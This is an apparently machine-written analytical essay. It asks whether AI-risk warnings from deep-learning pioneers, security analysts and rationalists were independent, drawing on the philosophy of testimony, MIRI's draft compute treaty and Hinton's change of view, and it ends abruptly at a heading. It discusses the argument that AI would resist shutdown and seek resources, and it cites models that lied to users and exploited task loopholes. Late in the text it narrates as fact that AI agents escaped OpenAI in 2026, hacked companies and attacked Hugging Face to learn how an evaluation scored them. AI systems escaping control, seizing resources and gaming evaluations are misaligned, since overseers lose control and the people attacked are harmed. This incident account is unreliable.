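# Did deep-learning pioneers, export-control analysts and rationalists reach their conclusions about AI risk independently?

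## The argument from independent agreement and how to test it

By mid-2023, scientists who had developed the central methods of artificial intelligence (AI), American national-security analysts, and members of an intellectual movement called the rationalist community were issuing overlapping warnings about advanced AI. Several of their recommendations also overlap, most visibly limits on the computing power available for building AI. When different people or groups reach the same or overlapping conclusions, their agreement is called convergence. How far it should persuade an outsider depends on the route each group took, meaning the history of evidence, argument and contact behind its view. Three witnesses who saw an accident from different street corners provide more evidence than one witness, but three people who read the same newspaper account of it do not.

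Current AI is built with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for helping to develop it. Hinton retired from Google in spring 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio told the Associated Press (2023) that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. LeCun disagreed with both, so the argument from convergence starts from only two of the three laureates.

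The national-security analysts work in government, think tanks and universities, and study how technology shifts power between states. One of their main tools is export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. In October 2022, the United States used them to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, which supply most of the processing power, or compute, that trains and runs AI. The analysts first worried about the military strength of a rival state. Some of them later also began to worry that an AI could escape its makers' control.

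The rationalist community grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the online forum LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Years before deep learning became the dominant method, rationalists were writing about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Their central fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Effective altruism became a major source of money and staff for work on AI risk.

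### The argument and its partial versions

The strongest version of the argument starts from the groups' different routes to AI. The pioneers spent their careers making neural networks work, so when they warn about those networks they are warning against their own achievement. The analysts came to AI through chips, supply chains and the military balance, and the rationalists through abstract reasoning about what a very capable agent would do. Each group had its own evidence and was prone to different mistakes. A flaw in a thought experiment should not mislead someone who watches networks train, and a scientist's regret should not mislead someone who counts chip shipments. If all three groups still reach similar conclusions, either the danger is real or three unrelated mistakes happened to produce the same result, which is improbable.

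Nobody appears to have published this three-route version in full. It is assembled from partial statements, most of which link only two people or two groups. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other, but they are colleagues in one field. The rationalist essay *The Problem* argues that AI laboratories are building something "likely to cause human extinction", and it cites Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as signatories of a public statement on the risk. The figure it quotes from Hinton, as advice to governments, is a 10% chance, well below "likely". A forum post, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, says that critics had complained that few machine-learning experts endorsed the movement's concerns, and that support from Hinton and Bengio gave the movement credibility. The author describes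 a friend who was won over by Hinton's words, and doubts that the friend should have moved so far on one expert's opinion.

The same kind of argument appears in diplomacy. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a Strategic Foresight Group report argues that it is no coincidence when policymakers in very different political systems settle on the same short list of dangers, including cyber escalation and help with biological weapons.

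A rival explanation is that the agreement was organised. The Logic's *Doom Inc* (2023) presented the open letters that Hinton and Bengio signed as part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince policymakers and the public of an existential threat. The two explanations can both be partly right, since an organiser can gather signatures from people who had already made up their minds. Deciding between them requires a clearer definition of independence.

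### What makes agreement informative

The idea that evidence from unlike sources carries special weight goes back at least to William Whewell, a nineteenth-century Cambridge polymath. Whewell held that a hypothesis earns much stronger support when it explains facts of a different kind from those that suggested it, and he called this "consilience", a jumping together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* sets out his model case, Newton's law of gravitation. Newton inferred from the motions of Jupiter's moons that a force draws them towards Jupiter and weakens with the square of the distance. He separately inferred from the planets' motions that a force of the same form draws them towards the sun. The law also explained falling bodies and the tides without any new assumption. Coko calls this a no-coincidence argument, since a false hypothesis would be unlikely to fit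 so many classes of fact.

Newton, however, connected the different kinds of fact by himself. Whewell's "consilience" referred to agreement among kinds of fact rather than among people, and *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* warns that later writers use the word for something considerably different. Agreement from a hundred more astronomers who had merely read Newton would have added no consilience in Whewell's sense.

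The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explained why varied support makes a conclusion more reliable. Each step added to a chain of reasoning weakens it, because the chain fails if any step fails, whereas parallel lines of support fail together only if every line fails. If *m* lines each have a probability *p* of failing, and their failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is *p* to the power *m*. Three independent lines that each fail one time in five will all fail together less than one time in a hundred. Wimsatt calls a result "robust" when such varied lines of support agree on it.

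He also used a case from biology that is closely relevant to AI to show that robustness can be an illusion. Group selection is the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, made by both sympathisers and sceptics, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's own experiments on laboratory populations of flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection. When Wade went back to the models, he found five common assumptions, all biologically unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt attributed this to the modellers' shared habits of simplification rather than to copying.

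Two opinions are independent to the extent that one would still be informative to someone who already knew the other and its sources. This is a better definition than lack of contact, because two thinkers who have never met may both picture intelligence as a single quantity that keeps growing and gives power to whoever has the most of it. If that picture is wrong, both will be wrong. A shared source is any person, text, dataset or funder that influenced two or more routes and could have passed the same error to each.

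A difference in subject matter is not enough to establish independence either. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish evidence that rests on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first kind does not by itself justify an argument from robustness. Chip-supply data and neural-network experiments are different materials, but that does not make conclusions drawn from them independent in the probabilistic sense. One camp in the survey by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) goes further and holds that any robustness will prove illusory as evidence under close examination. That seems too strong for testimony, where independence comes in degrees, but it is a fair warning that the burden of proof lies with whoever argues from agreement.

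### Experts who repeat other experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the most direct treatment of how a novice should respond when many experts take the same side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but counting them adds no evidence. The same is true of a second expert who adopts the first one's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as that rate is the same whether the opinion is true or false. Goldman calls such an expert a "non-discriminating reflector". A second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

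Goldman gives two ways to meet that condition. The second expert may reach the conclusion without relying on the first at all, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. Or the second expert may hear the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. The second way matters a great deal for AI, where almost everyone eventually read or met everyone else, because it means that contact lowers the value of agreement without necessarily eliminating it.

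Members of the same group can also influence each other's views. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post from June 2022, complained that people in its own community tended strongly to give weight to Yudkowsky's views, and that a bleak post of his had a large effect despite containing few substantial arguments. To the extent that this is true, a thousand rationalists who expect catastrophe represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

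Other philosophers think Goldman's conclusion is too severe. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind it is not true in general and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that even dependent opinions tend to add support. Barnett explains her point in *Belief Dependence* with an example of students in a logic exam, where Chad copies Beth's answer. If he checks the answer first, it has survived a check that a rival answer has not. If he checks only that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. His answer adds nothing only if he copies her without checking either, and in that case, Lackey says, he is not reasoning as her equal.

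Barnett accepts much of this but still defends the older view, using a different test: one opinion depends on another to the extent that someone who knew the second could have predicted the first. In his example, one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of people judge it by its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable. If the one person says female and the millions say male, a bystander should consider the two about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and anyone could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett's test suggests counting methods rather than people. It also narrows his disagreement with Lackey, since a critical reader's verdict is hard to predict and so is partly independent by his standard too.

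Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks we should look for tests that rule out competing explanations, rather than tests that are probabilistically independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens, in case the shape of the first explained the motion, and then powdered minerals, in case a vital force in living matter did. These experiments were nearly identical, so a fault in one would probably have been a fault in the next. They were still valuable because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open, until only movement within the fluid itself remained.

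Rival explanations of the agreement about AI risk include a persuasive literature, a common funder, professional self-interest and a mood that spread through one social circle. On Schupbach's view, another person's agreement strengthens the argument if that person would probably have stayed silent had one of these been the whole explanation. A scientist with a career invested in neural networks helps answer the charge that only outsiders fear them. A defence analyst helps answer the charge that the fear belongs to a Californian subculture, but does little to answer it if the analyst's job depends on that subculture's money.

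### A worked example

Suppose that an outsider thinks a claim is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an expert would affirm the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's affirmation is then four times as likely if the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule, the outsider multiplies the odds by four, so one affirmation raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

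The second and third reports each multiply the odds by four again if all three are independent given whether the claim is true, but they leave the odds unchanged if they merely repeat the first. There are also cases in between. For example, if a second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the second report doubles the odds.

| Second and third reports | Factors | Final odds | Probability |
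|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 to 9 | about 88% |
| Partly dependent | 4 × 2 × 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Repeat the first | 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 9 | about 31% |

Three people agree in every row, but the outsider ends anywhere from doubtful to nearly convinced. In this example, two fully independent reports would give 64%, the same as three partly dependent ones. Reliability also matters, since three independent reports that each only double the odds raise the probability to about 47%. If a fourth independent expert, as reliable as the original three, denied the claim, the probability would fall from 88% back to 64%.

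These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the reasoning. Nobody knows how much more likely Hinton would be to give his warning if AI were dangerous than if it were not, and a person's true factor may differ from one claim to the next.

### Three kinds of conclusion

That last difficulty is serious, because "agreement about AI risk" can mean agreement on at least three things. The first is a pair of factual claims, that AI will surpass people at most or all tasks and that people may fail to control it. Bengio makes both in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which describes a race towards entities that are smarter than humans and pursue their own goals, with no reliable method for making those goals compatible with ours. The second is the judgement that the matter is urgent. This depends partly on timelines, estimates of when AI will match or exceed human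 abilities, and partly on how much present sacrifice a future danger deserves. Two people can accept both factual claims and still disagree about urgency because one expects such AI in five years and the other in fifty. The third is policy recommendations, such as licensing, a pause in development, or limits on compute.

Agreement on one of these does not carry over to the others. The Associated Press noted as early as May 2023 that the scientists who were warning about AI did not necessarily agree on what the dangers were or how to prevent them. Agreement on policy is the easiest to mistake for wider agreement. An analyst may want to restrict chips because a rival's army would use them, and a rationalist because no army should have what they make possible. Both support a limit on compute, but the analyst may want America to go faster than China while the rationalist wants everybody to stop.

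In the worked example, if the analyst would have backed the chip limits whether or not AI could escape human control, that support doesn't change the odds that it could. The support may still be good evidence for other claims, such as that chips are a practical point at which to intervene.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to place a person or group between the rows of the table.

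One test of independence is what members of each group believed before they had contact with the others. Documents from the time are the best evidence, since people who have changed their minds tend to remember the change as tidier and more their own than it was. If someone published the conclusion, or its opposite, before meeting the other groups, we know where they started. Silence is very weak evidence, because someone who wrote nothing about AI risk may have been indifferent, may have worried privately or may never have thought about it.

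It matters what changed each person's belief, because an experiment, a new product, an argument in a book and a conversation with a friend differ in value as evidence. Two people who respond to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, share a source even if they never spoke. Each may still add something to the other's judgment if they bring different skills, like two doctors reading the same X-ray.

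The third question is what contact members of the three groups had with one another, and when, including reading, co-authorship, employment and grants. Contact that began after someone changed their mind cannot have caused the change, though it can shape what they go on to recommend. The subject of the contact also matters, because a scientist may get the factual claim from the laboratory and the policy from a campaigner.

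The hardest question is whether the person would probably have reached the conclusion without outside influence. No document can settle it, but comparisons help. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* records that LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate and that Bengio later assisted LeCun at Bell Labs, so the three shared much of their training and many of their intuitions. Their shared background clearly did not dictate a view on existential risk. A "yes" to this question also needs checking, because someone who would have sounded the alarm whatever the evidence had shown is independent of the other groups, but their warning is not evidence of the risk.

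## The rationalist route: from early warnings to a proposed ban

The rationalists' long written record makes it fairly easy to establish what they believed before deep learning became the dominant method. Their central argument began with earlier writers. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted that computers would probably outgrow the intellect of their inventors, and that we should then "expect the machines to take control". Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

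Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and added only as a proviso that it would have to be docile enough to tell us how to control it, so his argument was not mainly a warning. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* points out that this forecast failed.

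### Enthusiasts who changed their minds

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes an online discussion group that the Extropy Institute ran from California in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. They wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to end disease and death. Yudkowsky belonged to the group, and Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, joined in 1996. The two writers who did most to spread the argument that superintelligence is dangerous had therefore taken part in the same discussions, and both had supported it before they came to fear it.

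The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the aim of bringing about superintelligence sooner. In essays from 2008, its founder, Yudkowsky, recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. He gave up that assumption in the early 2000s. For some years he still hoped to build a superintelligence, but one with the right goals, and before anyone built one with the wrong goals. He changed his mind through reflection, not because of any new system or experiment. This is his own later account, but it fits the institute's history. According to Khatchadourian, by the time the institute began operating from Silicon Valley in 2005, Yudkowsky was publishing a stream of work on the dangers of AI.

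Bostrom took the same ideas into academic philosophy. He wrote his first paper on superintelligence in the 1990s, introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He then started a book about all existential risks, but the chapter on AI grew so long that it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. Khatchadourian credits Bostrom with bringing rigour to the ideas more than with inventing them. Bostrom examined the argument critically and told readers that many of the book's points were probably wrong, so he was not, in Goldman's terms, a mere reflector of the mailing list. Even so, *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays share too much history to count as two separate lines of support.

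### The argument about goals

Good's argument was about how intelligent machines could become. Yudkowsky and Bostrom added three claims about what such machines would want.

One claim is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill does not determine which goal to pursue. A highly intelligent machine could have no goal except winning a board game.

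Another is that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would help achieve most goals. The board-game machine would win more reliably with more computers, and it could not win if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and prevent shutdown, even without malice or a survival instinct. Bostrom calls these "instrumental goals" because they help the machine achieve its final goal, whatever that is.

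The remaining claim is that good goals are hard to specify. Bostrom compares the problem to fairy tales about genies, in which a careless wish turns into a curse. If all three claims hold, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would compete with people for resources and resist correction, and people would probably lose. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it could be completed before anyone knew that deep learning would succeed.

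Support for the claims varies. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal rests on reasoning alone, and it concerns only which goals are possible, not which ones a particular training method will produce. The claim about resources and shutdown also began as pure reasoning, because no machine of the time could plan well enough to test it.

There was some evidence from the beginning that goals are hard to specify. Khatchadourian describes Eurisko, a 1981 program that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. It easily beat its human opponents in a national tournament, and they insisted on new rules. The following year it won again by making its damaged ships sink themselves.

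This last claim has changed since then. Bostrom's genie misunderstands a wish, but current language models usually understand what people mean. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a different difficulty. Automated training, rather than line-by-line programming, shapes a modern AI's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. The worry is now that an AI may understand what people want and still pursue something else. So part of the modern argument comes from observing deep learning, and only the older part could have anticipated it.

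The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Good treats intelligence as a quantity of power that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine, when any real mind is good at some problems and bad at others. Several groups share Good's picture, so it could mislead them all at once. The prominent rationalist blogger Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the argument needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He recalls a 2022 debate about models that could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander adds that the models that translate best also tend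 to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is good evidence that abilities rise together and do not stop at the level sceptics expected. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, which also requires each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next.

### Two meetings with AI scientists

In 2007 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Horvitz had been friendly with Good, who called many of his ideas "partly baked". Horvitz now saw people outside the field treating one of those ideas like a Bible, and he thought AI researchers should examine it even if they considered it crazy.

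The panel he organised met in 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research. Most participants were sceptical of the intelligence explosion. They did not know whether intelligence could keep growing as Good imagined, or whether software could rewrite itself without crippling breakdowns. Bart Selman, a co-organiser, summed up the mood: "it's all academic—it's not going to happen." David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that the next fifty years would be safe. But the panel concluded that near-term problems deserved more attention, and some members worried that the transhumanists had created a false sense of urgency.

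This meeting shows that leading AI scientists encountered the argument through the transhumanists, so later agreement was not an independent discovery. It also shows that the argument alone did not convince them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, held another closed meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Bostrom attended, along with AI researchers and legal scholars. "These are not people who are usually in the same room," Tegmark told Khatchadourian. This time the meeting produced an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and many prominent researchers signed it. Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research, and academics applied for the money.

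Between the two meetings, deep learning had begun to break records in speech, vision and translation. Bostrom's book had also appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of the new interest came from those results and how much from his argument. That interest was limited. The letter asked for research but proposed no restrictions, and most researchers remained more concerned about privacy, jobs and weapons. Hinton told Bostrom at a London conference that year that he expected AI no sooner than 2070.

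Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did more than anyone to connect the two communities. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook. They ended the first edition, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded, and they discussed Yudkowsky's work in the third, in 2009. So Russell raised the question before the rationalist community existed, but he knew the rationalists' answer years before he became a public advocate.

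Russell gave Khatchadourian two reasons for taking the danger seriously. Progress had surprised nearly all of his contemporaries, as when a four-legged robot recovered its balance after a kick. He had also studied how physicists responded to the prospect of nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark, thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. Russell concluded that the missing breakthroughs in AI could come just as suddenly. He added that Bostrom and others had described problems superintelligence might cause, and that as far as he knew nobody had proved them unreal.

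Goldman would count Russell's agreement as a partly independent report, because Russell knew the rationalists' reasons, could check them against decades of technical experience, and still endorsed them. He also claimed less than they did, arguing that the problem was open rather than that catastrophe was likely. His arguments later influenced Bengio.

### From research to limits on computing power

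For most of its history, MIRI responded to the danger with technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope in this research. On 1 April that year, he published a post announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that it was obvious that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

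In a March 2023 TIME essay, Yudkowsky called for limits on compute. He wanted governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over time. He also wanted them to be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, this was one of the "radical calls" that made him so controversial.

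MIRI itself followed within a year. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced "a major shift in focus" from technical research to public communication and policy. The staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the objective as "Shut it Down". By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research.

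Others had used or proposed the same instrument earlier. The American chip controls of October 2022 preceded the TIME essay by five months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) included draft text for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, two years before MIRI published its own agreement.

Scher and colleagues' paper, from MIRI's governance team, takes much of its technical detail from the works it cites. For ways of checking how chips are used, it cites *Secure, Governable Chips* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, and a report from RAND, a research organisation with a long history of military work. The RAND report's title includes the numbers of the export-control categories that cover AI chips. Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, is an author of that report and six other cited works. Influence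 also ran the other way, since Scher co-wrote an Oxford study of verification that the paper cites.

The rationalists' fear of losing control of AI clearly predates their contact with the security analysts, but their plan for controlling chips does not. The two groups' agreement on compute limits therefore provides little independent evidence that such limits would work.

### The book and the draft treaty

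In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI for concrete proposals, and a draft treaty accompanied the book. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that its drafters are not policymakers and calls its numbers guesses. Scher and colleagues released a revised version that November. The original had a fifteen-member executive council, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The revision gives the initial decisions to the United States and China, which must both agree.

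The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an AI. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. Further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³ operations. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about thirty models had already used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of the scale leading companies had reached.

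To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at their full rated speed. Running at that speed without pause, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the prohibited one in two years, which is why the drafters are willing to leave smaller clusters alone.

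A limit on training operations becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal maximum in five years would match one that takes 243 times as many operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Signatories could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facility involved. The halt might last for decades, and unlike export controls, it would bind the United States as well as its rivals.

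Scher and colleagues make a case for a halt that does not depend on MIRI's own estimate of the danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, cite Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20%, and note that people who do not fear misaligned AI may want a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or war. This is sensible coalition-building, but it means that support for the treaty would reveal little about what its supporters believe.

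In its May 2026 summary, MIRI still proposed the ban and kept the idea of reaching it in stages, which Scher and colleagues had set out in 2025. In the summary, the stages start with American and Chinese promises not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then move through limited information sharing to binding limits. The wider community disagrees more about tactics than about the goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes Alexander's criticism of campaigns that mainly urge developers to stop unilaterally, but reports that Alexander still supports a global pause.

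### An argument older than its evidence

Critics can fairly object that people who had never seen a capable AI worked out most of this argument. An early prediction is in principle better evidence if later systems bear it out, because nobody could have fitted it to the results, but the failed predictions have to count too. Good's forecast failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls another failure, Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. These failures weaken confidence in the rationalists' dates more than in their claims about goals, which set no date.

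By 2025 there was direct evidence on those claims. Scher and colleagues cite studies in which models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent both. These studies support the claim that good goals are hard to instil, but they do little to distinguish the rationalist theory from the more ordinary explanation that software exploits whatever its makers measure, as Eurisko did in 1981.

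Events in 2026 came closer to the prediction about resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. No one had asked the agents to seize anything, but they did so in pursuit of a narrow goal, much as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. A theory of ordinary loophole-seeking would more readily predict the cheating than the organised break-in.

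The forecast of extinction depends on whether such agents would defeat a determined human effort to stop them, which the episode did not test. The critics in *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* complain that no observation could count against the forecast. The complaint has some force against the claim that everyone will die, since people could confirm it only when it was too late. It has much less force against the claims about goals, because agents that never sought extra resources or resisted correction, however capable they became, would have been evidence against those claims.

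The prediction could also have helped cause what it predicted. Language models learn from public text, which includes decades of fiction and argument about machines that escape their makers. An agent may seek resources because they are useful for almost any goal, or partly because it is imitating the AIs in those stories. The more it is imitating them, the less its behaviour confirms the reasoning that predicted it, though the behaviour is still dangerous.

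## Hinton's route: digital computation and a change of timing

Hinton made his 2015 forecast that AI would come "no sooner than 2070" in a conversation with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. He added that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked about this, Hinton explained that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, not that AI would cause extinction. Khatchadourian then asked him separately whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. The only exception he gave was a baby controlling its mother, which he attributed to biological hardwiring.

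Eight years before his public warning, Hinton already held one of its main premises and had met the best-known academic advocate of the rationalist argument, but neither seems to have troubled him much. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) quotes him as saying that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". His earlier qualms were about how people would use AI, for example in autonomous weapons or fake news. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Hinton had long thought of neural networks as a project that might succeed a century later, after his death. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its world-destroying AI was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising.

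The premise about control adds little independent support. Bostrom made a similar comparison between people and gorillas, and as early as 1951 Turing expected machines to take control. Hinton may well have reached the idea independently, but it is fairly obvious. In 2015 he lacked a reason to believe that machines capable of taking control were close.

### An attempt to save electricity

That reason came from a project on energy use. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between artificial neurons. A digital computer stores these numbers as data and uses a lot of power to process them. During his last years at Google, Hinton worked on analog chips in which the electrical conductance of each connection would replace the stored number, making the weights physical, as they are in the brain. He told Rothman that this would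 cut power use from a megawatt to thirty watts.

But no two analog chips behave in exactly the same way, so weights that work on one are useless on another, and when a chip fails, what it has learned is lost. Hinton called this "mortal computing". Analog hardware also rules out backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. That calculation needs an exact model of what the hardware did with the input, and nobody has one for an individual analog chip. Hinton devised a substitute called Forward-Forward and presented it in December 2022 at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference.

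That week he discussed it with Radical Ventures, an investment firm he had put money into. He described being unable to copy what one computer had learned to another as a drawback worth accepting for low power consumption. Anyone who wanted a billion analog computers to do something would have to train each one separately, which would be "like having a billion toddlers". He imagined a cheap toaster that began stupid and gradually learned about bread. He expressed no alarm in the published interview, which is the best evidence of what he thought before he changed his mind because it does not depend on his memory.

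Weeks later, by his own account, Hinton concluded from the same facts that the ability to copy weights, which he had been willing to give up, was an advantage no brain could match. For fifty years he had assumed that brains were better than computer models and that imitating them would improve the models. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes how his AI instead became less capable as he made it more like a brain.

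### Many copies, one set of weights

Suppose that *K* computers each run a copy of the same digital model, with identical weights *w*. Each copy reads a different part of the training data and uses backpropagation to compute a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error on that part. The copies then average their gradients, *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, and all make the same update:

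*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After the update the copies are still identical, and each has learned from all the data, though each piece was processed by only one copy. The averaging works because each weight does the same job in every copy. Two people's brains are wired differently, so their connection strengths can't be averaged in this way.

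People have to teach one another through their outputs instead. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Hinton says that in conversation he produces sentences and the listener works out how to change their synapses so that they might have said the same thing. He says copies of a digital model can share "trillions of bits".

His other figures let us check this. In a television interview excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he said the largest chatbots have about a trillion connections. If a computer stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a full set of weights or weight changes comes to 16 trillion bits. Linguists estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits per second. At that rate, conveying 16 trillion bits would take about 410 billion seconds, or 13,000 years of nonstop talking. A network link carrying 100 billion bits per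 second would take less than three minutes.

This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the bits in a weight update are redundant or noise, and a short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who already knows the subject. But even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, the speaker would still need 13 years.

Hinton also thinks that digital models may have a better learning method. He told the same interviewer that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as a large chatbot, yet the chatbot knows far more. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton estimates the chatbot knows a thousand times as much as a person. If those figures were exact, each artificial connection would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge as a biological one, but the thousand is an impression rather than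 a measurement.

This part of the case is weaker. A chatbot has read far more than any person, so its knowledge does not show that it learns more from each example. LeCun, who disagrees with Hinton about the danger, notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. Hinton's difficulties with analog learning could also reflect the methods he tried rather than a limit on brains. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a May 2023 lecture, claims only that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure "yet found" for analog hardware. The advantage of copying does not depend on this part of the case.

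### Jokes and dates

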